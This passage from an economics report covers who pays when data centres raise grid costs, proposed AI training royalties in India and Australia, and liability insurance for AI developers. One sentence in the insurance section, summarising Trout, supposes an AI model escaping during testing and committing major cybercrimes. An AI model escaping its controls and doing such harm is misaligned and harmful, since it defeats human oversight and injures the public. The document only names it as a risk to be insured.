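The main difference is that Dominion sets a minimum charge for power plants, which it builds itself and pays for through customers' bills, whereas AEP Ohio's customers get their electricity from a competitive market. Under Dominion's minimums, a site that reserved 100 MW and used 50 MW would pay for 85 MW of wires and 60 MW of generation. The Virginia class is defined by how much electricity a customer uses and how steadily, so there is no need to decide which buildings count as data centres.

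In the same case, the Virginia commission allowed Dominion to raise its yearly base revenue by $566 million in 2026. The company had asked for $822 million. Households therefore got some protection from data centres in the future and a higher bill straight away. (Virginia's legislature has separately approved a tax on data centres' electricity, which is closer to a levy on computing.)

### How much have data centres added to bills?

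The largest estimates come from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. It recalculated capacity auction results without data centre demand and compared them with the actual results.

| Year from June | Cost of the auction | Amount attributed to data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |

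These amounts come to $23.1 billion, about half of the total. The method is transparent, but it assumes that power plants would have made the same offers without data centres. Some plants might have closed instead, leaving prices higher than the monitor calculated. In the last two auctions, the price cap also limited how much data centres could raise prices.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reviewed utilities' local transmission projects in seven PJM states and added up the cost of those built to connect data centres. By its count, utilities passed $4.3 billion of these costs to customers in general in 2024. That sum is the cost of the equipment, which customers repay over decades. The data centres will pay part of it through their own transmission charges, so the net cost to other customers should be smaller.

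*Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found that existing rates divided costs fairly between data centres and other customers. But it modelled the state's future grid and projected that data centre growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, before inflation, because even a fair share of the system's costs would rise as the whole system became more expensive.

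Nationally, however, states where electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. This finding comes from *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025), by Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle. Growth of 10% in electricity use was associated with a price reduction of about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, that would be worth $5.40 a month if it shared equally in the benefit. The likely reason is that new customers help pay for existing wires and plants, as described in the top row of the first table.

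Amazon commissioned a study from the consultancy E3, which similarly estimated that a typical 100 MW Amazon data centre would pay its utility about $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve. Amazon has an obvious interest in this result, but it is plausible for sites on grids with spare capacity.

Differences in timing and geography help reconcile the two sets of findings. The Berkeley data end in 2024, before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. Comparing states also misses costs that cross state lines. If Virginia's data centres raise the capacity price in New Jersey, the higher cost appears in a state with little growth, which makes growth look even better by comparison. Large customers probably did lower rates in many places while the grid had spare capacity. PJM has largely used up that capacity, so the national average from 2019 to 2024 is a poor guide to how the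 next data centre there will affect rates.

### The federal rules so far

State commissions cannot deal with these regional costs alone. FERC oversees what utilities charge for interstate transmission, and each state then decides how its customers share the bill. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and expects data centres to account for 30 GW of that.

In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked FERC to consider standard rules for connecting large customers. That December, FERC ordered PJM to offer new services for data centres built beside power plants. On 18 June 2026, FERC gave all six regional grid operators under its authority 60 days to justify or change their rules for large customers. It tentatively defined large customers as new sites of 50 MW or more that connect to high-voltage lines.

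The order to PJM proposed two protections against shifting costs. PJM would publish, in one searchable place, the cost of the upgrades each large customer requires. The customer's electricity supplier, or the customer itself where it buys transmission directly, would sign an agreement accepting responsibility for those costs. White & Case, a law firm, describes this as a minimum contribution to the transmission owner's revenue, much like Ohio's minimum charge.

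Consumer advocates from five states objected that FERC had not addressed who pays for upgrades to the wider network, Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. FERC answered in the June order that it can regulate transmission rates but must leave retail bills to the states. Better data would help state commissions, but only if they chose to use it.

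PJM and its transmission owners then asked for more time, and FERC (2026) paused the case for 90 days in August. By early October the Energy Department had urged PJM to track projects that developers delay, shrink or cancel, so that it could charge the right customers for new power plants (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

Under a separate PJM plan, large customers that had not brought matching new generation would have been the first to lose power in a shortage. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In March, FERC had also denied the market monitor's request to confirm that PJM may refuse customers it cannot reliably serve (RTO Insider, 2026, *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish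 PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*). PJM therefore has few ways to turn data centres away when power is short, and the price cap limits how much it can deter them with higher prices.

The grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November. PJM proposed studying new customers and new power plants together in a one-year review, and other operators proposed rules on flexible use and on customers that bring their own capacity (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). In June, FERC had suggested that studying a large customer's request should take no more than 60 to 90 days. FERC normally has 60 days to rule on such filings, which would mean a decision by mid-January 2027, about 15 months after the Energy Secretary's request.

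In March 2026 data centre developers signed a White House pledge to protect households from higher electricity prices. FERC welcomed the pledge, but a household can't rely on it in a rate case unless a commission or a contract makes it binding.

### A bribed legislature and an accused regulator

The commission that approved AEP's tariff was at the centre of a major corruption scandal a few years earlier. FirstEnergy, another Ohio utility, paid about $60 million to a group secretly controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the state's House of Representatives. In 2019 Householder pushed through a law that gave $1.3 billion to two nuclear plants owned by a FirstEnergy subsidiary. He was convicted in 2023 and sentenced to 20 years in prison.

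FirstEnergy also admitted, in a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had paid $4.3 million to a company controlled by Sam Randazzo, shortly before he became chair of the Ohio commission, so that he would use his office in its interests. Under Randazzo, the commission cancelled a requirement for FirstEnergy's utilities to file a 2024 rate case that could have lowered their revenue. He resigned in November 2020 after the FBI searched his home. Federal prosecutors charged him with bribery and embezzlement in 2023, and state charges followed. He pleaded not guilty and died in April 2024, before any trial.

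The nuclear subsidy would have cost each household 85 cents a month, while FirstEnergy had more than a billion dollars at stake, an imbalance of the kind Stigler described. A court blocked the charge before it began, and lawmakers repealed it in 2021. In November 2025, more than six years after the law passed, the commission ordered FirstEnergy to pay about $250 million in penalties and refunds over its conduct.

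Nothing similar has emerged about the data centre tariff. Unlike the nuclear law, the tariff case had rich, well-informed companies on both sides.

### Elected and appointed commissioners

Governors appoint utility commissioners in most states, including Ohio, while voters elect them in about ten. *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, used state data from 1960 onwards and found lower household electricity prices where voters chose the regulators.

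They reason that a voter choosing a governor has many issues to weigh, and electricity regulation is rarely the most important. A governor can therefore appoint commissioners the utilities like without losing many votes, whereas a candidate for an elected commission has little to campaign on besides regulation. But few states switched between appointing and electing commissioners during those years, so the evidence comes mostly from comparing states, whose power prices may have differed for other reasons.

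Lower prices can also have a cost. John Formby, Banamber Mishra and Paul Thistle found in *Public Utility Regulation and Bond Ratings* (1995) that utilities had worse credit ratings in states with elected commissioners. Worse ratings raise borrowing costs, which customers eventually pay. Low water bills in England and low home insurance rates in California also proved costly later.

Elections can be slow to change what a regulator does. In November 2025, after a campaign largely about electricity bills and data centres, Georgia voters replaced two of the state's five utility commissioners. Before the winners took office, the commission approved about 10 GW of new power supply, mostly for data centres, and the state's customers could be paying for it for decades.

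### Contracts that other customers cannot read

Many large customers negotiate a *special contract* with the utility instead of paying a published tariff. The commission then approves the contract, and the price is often kept secret.

Suppose serving a data centre costs a utility $60 million a year, and the contract brings in $50 million. If the commission does not notice the gap at the next rate case, the utility can recover the other $10 million from its remaining customers. With a million households, that is $10 a year each. The utility loses nothing and earns a return on whatever it built for the data centre.

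Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School examined nearly 50 regulatory proceedings in *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025). They argue that commissions often approve these contracts with little scrutiny, and that utilities have both the motive and the means to shift costs to other customers. Because the prices are secret, Martin and Peskoe can more easily show how costs could be shifted than measure the amount. The secrecy also prevents utilities from proving that other customers aren't paying these costs.

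Louisiana's elected commission approved three gas-fired plants in August 2025, mainly to serve a huge data centre for Meta. Meta's contract with the utility, Entergy, runs for 15 years, but gas plants commonly operate for 30 or more. The public cannot see most of the contract's terms. Ohio's tariff has a similar gap between contract length and equipment life, but anyone can read the price and work out who would pay if a data centre left.

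## Royalties for AI training data in India and Australia

India and Australia are both considering ways to make AI developers pay for the works they use, such as novels and news reports. Nothing measures how much each work contributes to a model the way a meter measures a data centre's power use. India has published a detailed plan in which a government committee would set the price. Australia has published much less, and some of its reported options come from a leak.

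### India's compulsory licence

In April 2025 India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which oversees the Copyright Office, formed a committee on AI and copyright. DPIIT published the committee's plan that December in its *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright Part 1* (2025). *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025), by the think tank Open Future, called the plan probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to arrange payment for training data.

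Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully, and the owner could not refuse. Developers would still have to pay for access to paywalled work. A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the royalties and divide them among organisations that each represent one class of work, such as music or literature. Those organisations would pay anyone who had registered a work with them, including non-members.

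The government would appoint a committee to set the royalty rate. Its members would be senior officials and experts in law, economics and technology, plus one representative each for the collecting body and AI developers. The committee would review the rate every three years, and anyone affected could challenge it in court.

DPIIT points out that Indian ministries already manage rail fares, fertiliser subsidies and the price of subsidised grain. These are weak precedents for setting royalties, because a railway ministry can look up what its own trains cost to run, while the rate committee would have to value other people's property.

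### Why the committee chose revenue

The working paper rejects the usual ways of calculating a royalty. A radio station can count how often it plays a song, but a developer can rarely trace a model's answers to any one of the works used to train it. The paper also questions whether the Shapley value, which American royalty judges have often considered, can capture the interactions inside a neural network. It therefore proposes a flat percentage of a developer's gross global revenue from the AI system, before tax.

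Developers would pay every year, but only after they started selling the system. The committee reasoned that an upfront fee would suit large companies and keep start-ups out. India's technology ministry wanted to exempt developers below a minimum revenue, but most of the committee thought this unnecessary because a small firm would owe little. Developers already earning money from trained systems would also have to pay, so that newcomers would not face a cost that established firms had escaped.

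The paper does not propose a percentage, but it mentions a case in which Indian FM stations had to pay music owners 2% of their advertising revenue. At 2%, a developer with $1 billion in global revenue would owe $20 million a year. A start-up with $500,000 in revenue would owe $10,000, even if it was losing money.

Charging the royalty on global revenue makes it much larger. If the first developer earned $50 million of its revenue in India, it would owe $20 million, or 40% of its Indian revenue. A 2% charge on Indian revenue alone would raise $1 million. If ten countries copied the Indian plan at the same rate, the developer would owe them 20% of its global revenue. A global base stops developers from lowering the bill by booking Indian sales elsewhere, but many countries could not adopt one unless they agreed to share the proceeds.

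Revenue is also a poor measure of harm. In the paint factory example, a charge on paint gave the factory no reason to filter its effluent. Likewise, a developer that trained on ten thousand books would owe the same percentage of its revenue as one that trained on ten million.

The plan makes one exception, for proprietary data, meaning data that a developer owns or has licensed. If 40% of a developer's training data were proprietary, a 2% rate would fall to 1.2%. The rate committee would work out the formula. If the committee counted text generated by a developer's own models as proprietary, the developer could halve its rate by adding as much synthetic text as it took from other people, without using any less of their work.

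### When AI is one feature of a larger product

AI revenue is easy to identify when a company sells only a chatbot subscription, but harder when AI is part of a larger product. Suppose an office software package costs $10 a month. The company adds an AI assistant, which it also sells separately for $10, and raises the price of the package to $13. The package has ten million subscribers.

| Revenue that counts | Per subscriber each month | Yearly royalty at 2% |
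|---|---|---|
| Whole price of the package | $13.00 | $31.2 million |
| Share in proportion to the two separate prices | $6.50 | $15.6 million |
| Increase in price when the assistant was added | $3.00 | $7.2 million |

The working paper doesn't specify which of these definitions to use. The first would also charge royalties on spreadsheets that have nothing to do with AI. The second depends on a list price that the company sets, and the same weakness led to the American dispute over Spotify's audiobooks. The third yields no royalty if the company adds the assistant without raising the product's price.

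A search engine that shows AI answers next to advertisements raises the same question, and a bank that trains a model for its own traders may have no AI revenue at all. CUTS, an Indian policy group, urged caution about using global revenue in its *Comments on the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, partly because the value AI adds is often indirect.

### Owners want a veto and developers want an exception

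Every content-industry representative the committee consulted wanted voluntary licensing, which would let owners refuse, so payment alone may not satisfy them. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026), from the Indian intellectual property blog SpicyIP, cites an informal survey in Spain in which authors preferred not to license their works to AI developers at all. The digital rights group SFLC.in objects in its *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* that the plan ignores open licences, under which authors share work on condition that others do the same.

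The committee answered that a developer could not negotiate with perhaps a billion owners of online material, and that refusals would leave gaps in the data and make models more biased. It also rejected a right to opt out, mainly because small creators may not know about it and could not tell whether a developer had ignored their opt-out.

That is a good reason to pay people who don't opt out, but not to stop others from opting out. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation's *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* suggests allowing opt-outs from the paid licence, and predicts that royalties would persuade more owners to stay in than an exception without payment would.

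Owners would keep some control through the rule on lawful access, because a newspaper, for example, could put its articles behind a paywall and set its own price. The Cyril Shroff Centre warns that many would do so, which would hurt ordinary readers. The rule is also vague. Arul George Scaria, a law professor in Bengaluru, asks whether a personal subscription that allows only private reading would count as lawful access for training (Scaria).

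Most technology companies asked for a *text and data mining exception*, which would let them copy works for computer analysis without permission or payment. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, dissented from the committee's plan and proposed an exception that copyright holders could opt out of. The committee replied that under such an exception creators would earn nothing from AI systems that compete with them, and would eventually produce less.

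The working paper cites research finding that writing jobs fell by 30% after the launch of ChatGPT. But Scaria notes that the paper offers no evidence that people will create fewer works. Even a model trained entirely on licensed or out-of-copyright text could compete for the same jobs, so a royalty on training would compensate some writers without removing that competition. For this reason, the Cyril Shroff Centre thinks policy should focus on what AI systems produce.

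### A tax in the name of copyright

Scaria argues that the plan is "a tax on AI developers". A radio station that plays songs without permission breaks the law, so a compulsory licence gives it permission it needs. If training does not infringe copyright, a developer gains nothing from the licence but still has to pay. Scaria would rather call the charge an AI tax and spend the money more widely, instead of giving it to a few large copyright holders.

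The working paper deliberately left open whether training infringes copyright. The committee thought that the courts could take too long and that developers needed legal certainty sooner. That is a reasonable defence of acting early, but it does not answer Scaria's objection. The objection seems right in economic terms, because the payment would depend mainly on a firm's sales and hardly at all on which works it used.

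The money might also do little for individual creators. Suppose developers paid 2% of their combined revenue of $20 billion, and owners registered 200 million works. An equal split of the $400 million would give each work $2 a year. Within the literary class, someone who registered 1,000 short articles would receive 1,000 times as much as someone who registered one novel. People could also register material that AI had written for them. The organisations could instead give more to valuable works, using measures such as website traffic and awards, but these reflect a work's popularity rather than how much a model learned from it.

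### Could the committee find the right rate?

*Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, argues that no single government body can determine an appropriate rate and that the market should set it. The committee would indeed have little to base a rate on, because a compulsory licence would make new Indian deals poor evidence of a market price, as it does for American webcasting. Deals abroad would provide some evidence, but many also cover the right to display articles to users.

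Capture by either industry looks unlikely, because owners and developers would have one seat each and officials and experts would outvote them. Political pressure is a greater risk, since a government that wants AI investment could favour a low rate. The Cyril Shroff Centre recommends equal numbers of owners and developers, with one government representative to break ties. That would bring in more information, but whenever the two sides disagreed, one official would set the price.

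The same group considers a three-year review too slow for a technology that changes within months. At the pace METR measured in 2026, AI time horizons would double ten times between reviews. However, the royalty is a percentage of a developer's sales, so it would grow with them between reviews. Only the percentage would go out of date, for instance if developers came to rely less on human writing.

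Litigation may cause longer delays than the review cycle. The working paper admits that setting rates for broadcasters in India "takes years" and proposes a deadline for the new committee. But that deadline would not bind the courts that hear challenges to the committee's rates. The Cyril Shroff Centre wants all such challenges to go to the Supreme Court, so that high courts cannot reach conflicting decisions.

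### A silent committee and a court ruling

The government extended its consultation on the plan to 6 February 2026 (Storyboard18 (2026)). An official had said in December that copyright law would change within three years (LexisNexis' *Copyright Act likely to be amended to address AI issues* (2025)). The committee had also promised a second paper, on copyright in AI output, in about two months (Deccan Chronicle's *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights*), but had not prepared it by 4 October (Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026)). The royalty plan does not depend on the second paper, but the delay suggests that the work has slowed.

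Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court took up the question that the committee had left open. The news agency ANI had sued OpenAI for training its models on ANI's articles, and asked for an injunction until the trial. Justice Amit Bansal refused on 24 July 2026, taking the preliminary view that OpenAI's training was *fair dealing*, a use that Indian copyright law permits without a licence. According to *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026), this was the first Indian decision to consider whether training a large language model infringes copyright.

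The judge reasoned that developing a model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from many sources (Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*). The committee made much the same argument against voluntary licensing. A single blanket licence would avoid the problem.

The finding of fair dealing is more of a problem for the royalty plan, because it supports Scaria's claim that developers would be paying for something they may already be allowed to do. Parliament could still impose the charge, but the law would have to require payment even when training counts as fair dealing. The rate would also be harder to justify by comparison with a free market, where a willing buyer would pay nothing for a right it already had.

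The ruling is interim, and the court could decide differently after a trial. The Hindustan Times opinion article *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) warned developers not to misread it as permission. For now, the ruling weakens copyright owners' bargaining position. Some owners who opposed a compulsory licence because it took away their veto may come to prefer it to no payment.

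### Australia's options

Australia started with a firmer promise to creators. In November 2024, a Senate committee recommended that developers disclose the copyrighted works in their training data and pay for them. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic adviser, raised the idea of a copyright exception for text and data mining in August 2025, but the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out that October. In July 2026, the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, went further, saying artists should control the "price and value of their work".

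Two months later, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on leaked plans that seemed to take the opposite approach. This report relies mainly on opponents' accounts of the leak. In a joint letter with other copyright groups, News/Media Alliance (2026) cited reports that ministers were considering legal protection for developers who either paid into a funding pool or signed a set number of deals with copyright owners. The letter also mentioned a vague form of *extended collective licensing*, in which a collecting society licenses works on behalf of non-members as well as members.

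On 2 November a coalition of creative industries wrote that it understood the options to include statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and quotas for deals. It added that the government had released no legislative text (Digital Creators Coalition, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026), the Guardian reported that copyright owners could use digital protections to block training under the models in the government's consultation.

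The options differ most in who would set the price. The table shows each option in its usual form, though the eventual law could change that.

| Option | Who would set the price | Basis for the option |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | The collecting society and developers, or the Copyright Tribunal if they cannot agree | Creators' account of what the government is considering |
| Extended collective licence | The collecting society and developers, by negotiation | Creators' accounts |
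| Funding pool | The government, or the developers themselves if contributions are voluntary | Reports of the leak |
| Quota of deals | Each owner and developer, after the government sets the number | Reports of the leak, and creators' accounts |

A statutory licence would be the most familiar choice, because Australian schools already copy books and articles under one, and the Copyright Tribunal can decide what they pay. The tribunal could also set rates for AI training, so no new body would be needed, but it would face the same shortage of evidence as India's committee. Under an extended collective licence, copyright owners who dislike the rate can normally opt out, which gives the collecting society a reason to bargain for a decent one.

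The funding pool would be the weakest corrective price. If every developer paid the same fixed sum, the charge would not depend on how many works each one used. If each paid a share of its revenue, Australia would in effect have the same charge as India, but no committee like India's to set it.

A quota could produce very low prices. Suppose a developer needs five deals, and twenty publishers would each accept $100,000 rather than get nothing. The developer can make them compete and pay about $500,000 in total, even if training on all twenty archives is worth far more to it. The other fifteen publishers would get nothing, as would almost every individual author. A minimum value for each deal would help, but the government would have to set it.

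Australia has used the threat of regulation to encourage deals before. Under a 2021 law, the government can designate a digital platform, and if the platform then fails to agree terms with news publishers, an arbitrator picks one side's final offer. Google and Meta signed deals with publishers before the government had designated either of them, but Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals. The threat got publishers paid without officials having to estimate the value of news, but the payments depended on the platforms continuing to take the threat seriously.

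Many groups oppose the new options. News/Media Alliance argues that they would amount to the exception the government had rejected, and that opt-outs have not worked in Europe. ArtsHub's *An opt‑out system for AI companies to access creative works* (2026) objects on legal grounds that an opt-out forces creators to act to protect rights they already hold. All 23 members of a British creators' alliance signed a letter against an opt-out in October (Creators' Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026)). In November APRA, the songwriters' collecting society, launched a campaign called "Not theirs to take", which The Guardian supports (The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026)).

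These groups all have money at stake, and they are responding partly to plans that the government has not published. But their complaint about the price is fair. A statutory licence would take away the control that Albanese promised in July, whoever set the rate. Under the other options, owners would probably keep some control only if they knew enough to opt out or were big enough to win one of the deals.

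## Liability insurance premiums for AI developers

A liability insurance premium charges a developer for accidents that have not happened yet, whereas a royalty pays people whose work the developer has already used. If an AI system shuts down a power grid, the victims may sue its developer, and an insurer that has promised to pay such claims must estimate in advance how likely they are. California's home insurers had a record of past fires, but AI insurers have almost no large losses on which to base their estimates.

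### Why a developer might take too little care

A firm is *judgment-proof* when it could not pay for the harm it might cause. A court can order a company worth $2 billion to pay $10 billion, but the company has only $2 billion to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit does not fully deter it.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, which makes the expected harm $100 million a year. Better security that costs $30 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth having. Whether the developer buys it depends on how much of that $50 million the developer itself would save.

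| Developer's position | Its yearly saving from better security | Does it buy the security? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, assets of $2 billion | $10 million | No |
| No insurance, assets above $10 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, premium follows the risk | $50 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, premium ignores the security | Nothing | No |

With full insurance and an accurate premium, the developer pays $100 million a year without the extra security and $50 million with it. The premium is a corrective price because it equals the expected harm. But if the insurer cannot tell whether the developer has improved its security, the developer saves nothing by improving it, and has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. Economists call this loss of incentive *moral hazard*.

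A judgment-proof developer will not buy full cover voluntarily, because the $100 million premium is more than the $20 million a year it expects to lose without insurance (a 1% chance of losing everything it has). This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory. That argument does not apply to a developer that could pay the whole $10 billion, because it already has enough reason to buy the security.

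### When insurers make firms safer

Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) sets out a framework for predicting when that happens. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, so he has an interest in the answer, although the company did not fund the research.

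Trout first considers what makes firms careless before they buy insurance, because an insurer cannot improve the behavior of firms that already take the right amount of care. He finds little reason for firms to be careless about accidents that hurt their own customers, who can avoid dangerous products. He finds much more reason for carelessness about rare accidents that cause over $100 million of damage to outsiders, such as an AI model escaping during testing and committing major cybercrimes.

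Judgment-proofness turned out to matter less than he had expected. No company's insurance seems to exceed about $20 billion in total, so Trout asked whether AI developers could pay a bill of that size themselves. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. In mid-2025 many startups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed it only by raising more money. (The finances of such companies change quickly, so his figures for them are already old.)

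He gives more weight to other causes of carelessness. Developers are racing for market share, and rivals can copy the results of expensive safety research. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, but each considers only its own share of that damage. The company that builds the most powerful system fastest may also be the one that most underestimates the danger.

Trout's result depends on the $20 billion figure. A company that can pay $20 billion may be unable to pay $500 billion, which would leave it judgment-proof for the largest disasters. Ordinary insurance could not correct this, because no insurer could pay that much either.

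How much good insurers do also depends on whom they insure and against what. They put more effort into a few large companies than into millions of small customers. When a single claim could be ruinous, they study the risk beforehand instead of waiting to learn from claims. Insurers can also reduce risk by monitoring their customers. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, whose study Trout cites, found that American drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer.

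Liability insurers want fewer claims, which does not always mean less harm. Some insurers mainly teach the employers they cover how to avoid lawsuits, and some cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging findings hidden. Trout thinks clear and strict liability would make such tactics less useful, because a developer would have to pay even if nobody could prove it was careless.

### How insurers priced four other catastrophes

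Trout also checked how well insurers had priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. One measure is the *loss ratio*, the share of premiums paid out in claims, which insurers usually want to keep between 40% and 60%. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack led to $3 billion of insured losses, yet the loss ratio for cyber insurance that year was only 32.4%. Trout concludes that insurers had priced major attacks fairly well, although by his own benchmark a ratio below 40% suggests that they charged too much. They had also protected themselves by excluding or limiting coverage for the worst cases.

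Cyber loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to less secure networks, so he considers this a failure to foresee a pandemic rather than to price cyberattacks. That seems generous to the insurers, who had to pay the claims whatever the cause.

Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well because they had long modelled deaths from epidemics. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, and some lost that argument in court.

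Terrorism surprised insurers even more. Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

Nuclear power is Trout's best example of success. In 1981 Chernick and colleagues calculated from premiums that insurers were in effect expecting one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned study had estimated one per 20,000 years. In 1992 a review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, found that the insurers' estimate had been more accurate.

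The insurers' figure of one accident per 400 reactor-years now looks too pessimistic. At that rate, American reactors would have had about eight accidents that damaged a reactor's core in the more than 3,000 reactor-years they have run since, but they have had none. Reactors have probably become safer, and the insurers' inspections may have helped.

Trout concludes that insurers cope with risks they have identified but cannot measure, and fail badly with risks they have not thought of. AI poses both kinds. Insurers already recognize the risk of a large cyberattack, but they cannot price a disaster that nobody has imagined. A public body would not necessarily do better, since governments did not foresee the pandemic lockdowns or the September 11 attacks either.

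### How nuclear operators share the bill

The nuclear industry is also the main model for making AI developers share the cost of a disaster. American utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage.

The owner of each nuclear plant must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all large reactors split the rest equally, up to $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer can raise $15 billion. A 5% surcharge can bring the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability for one accident at that amount. If damages exceed the cap, Congress decides whether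 to pay more and where to find the money.

If an accident causes $2 billion of damage, insurers pay the first $500 million, and the remaining $1.5 billion comes to about $15.8 million per reactor. In a much larger accident, payments would be capped at $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take seven years.

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of companies, sells the first layer of nuclear liability insurance. It inspects each site and adds a surcharge where it finds more risk. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the cover. This premium is roughly a corrective price for the smaller accidents that the first layer covers.

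The second layer gives operators much less reason to be careful. An operator whose carelessness causes an accident pays the same as the owner of any other reactor, so preventing the accident would save it only about 1% of the damage in that layer. The prospect of losing its own plant is probably a stronger incentive. Five AI developers who shared a loss equally would have more reason to take care, because each would bear 20% of it. But to raise $15 billion, each would have to pay $3 billion.

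The second layer rises with inflation every five years. The charge per reactor was $121.3 million in early 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). The first layer rises whenever the insurers offer more, and InsuranceNewsNet's *NRC* notes that they do so at irregular intervals. In July 2023 they told the NRC that their limit would rise from $450 million to $500 million, and the new requirement took effect on 1 January 2024. The NRC changed its rule without a public consultation, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Increases Required Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023).

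The NRC can act within months because it copies a figure from the market, as Ofgem does with gas prices. But the figure measures how much insurers are willing to risk, not how much harm an accident could do. Trout notes that the insurers' limit, adjusted for inflation, is not much higher than it was in 1957.

No accident has yet reached the second layer. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and paid lost wages to more than 600 people and families. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, claims and legal costs had reached about $71 million, half of the $140 million available when the accident happened. The $71 million excludes damage to the plant. The NRC now also requires operators to carry $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up their own sites. They buy it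 from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan was far larger, involving three reactors and causing more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion, leaving nearly half of the damage for Congress to deal with.

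### What the liability cap is worth

The cap spares reactor owners from having to insure against damage above $16.3 billion, and nobody knows what that insurance would cost. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell extrapolated from existing premiums and estimated the saving at up to $33 million per reactor a year, in 2001 dollars. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that work, which reduced the estimate to about a tenth. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* instead used engineering studies of accident risk and estimated the saving at about $600,000.

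Heyes later rejected his own estimate, pointing out in a piece for the Cato Institute (2002) that the method assumes somebody at the insurance company knows the true risk. He thought nobody did, and called this "symmetric ignorance" to distinguish it from the usual information asymmetry. His objection also weakens Trout's best example, because the nuclear insurers' high premiums may have reflected caution more than knowledge of the risk.

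The highest of the three estimates is 55 times the lowest, even though nuclear power had been in commercial use for decades. Estimates for AI are unlikely to agree more closely.

### The market for AI cover

When Trout wrote in 2025, few policies mentioned AI. Brokers expected ordinary business insurance to pay for most of the AI accidents so far, such as false statements by a chatbot. Courts tend to side with the customer when a policy is ambiguous, which gives insurers a reason to exclude AI explicitly.

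In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American commercial insurer, drew up an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, and Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported that by August 2026 there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no insurer was offering replacement coverage with state-approved rates and wording. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that the exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability insurance.

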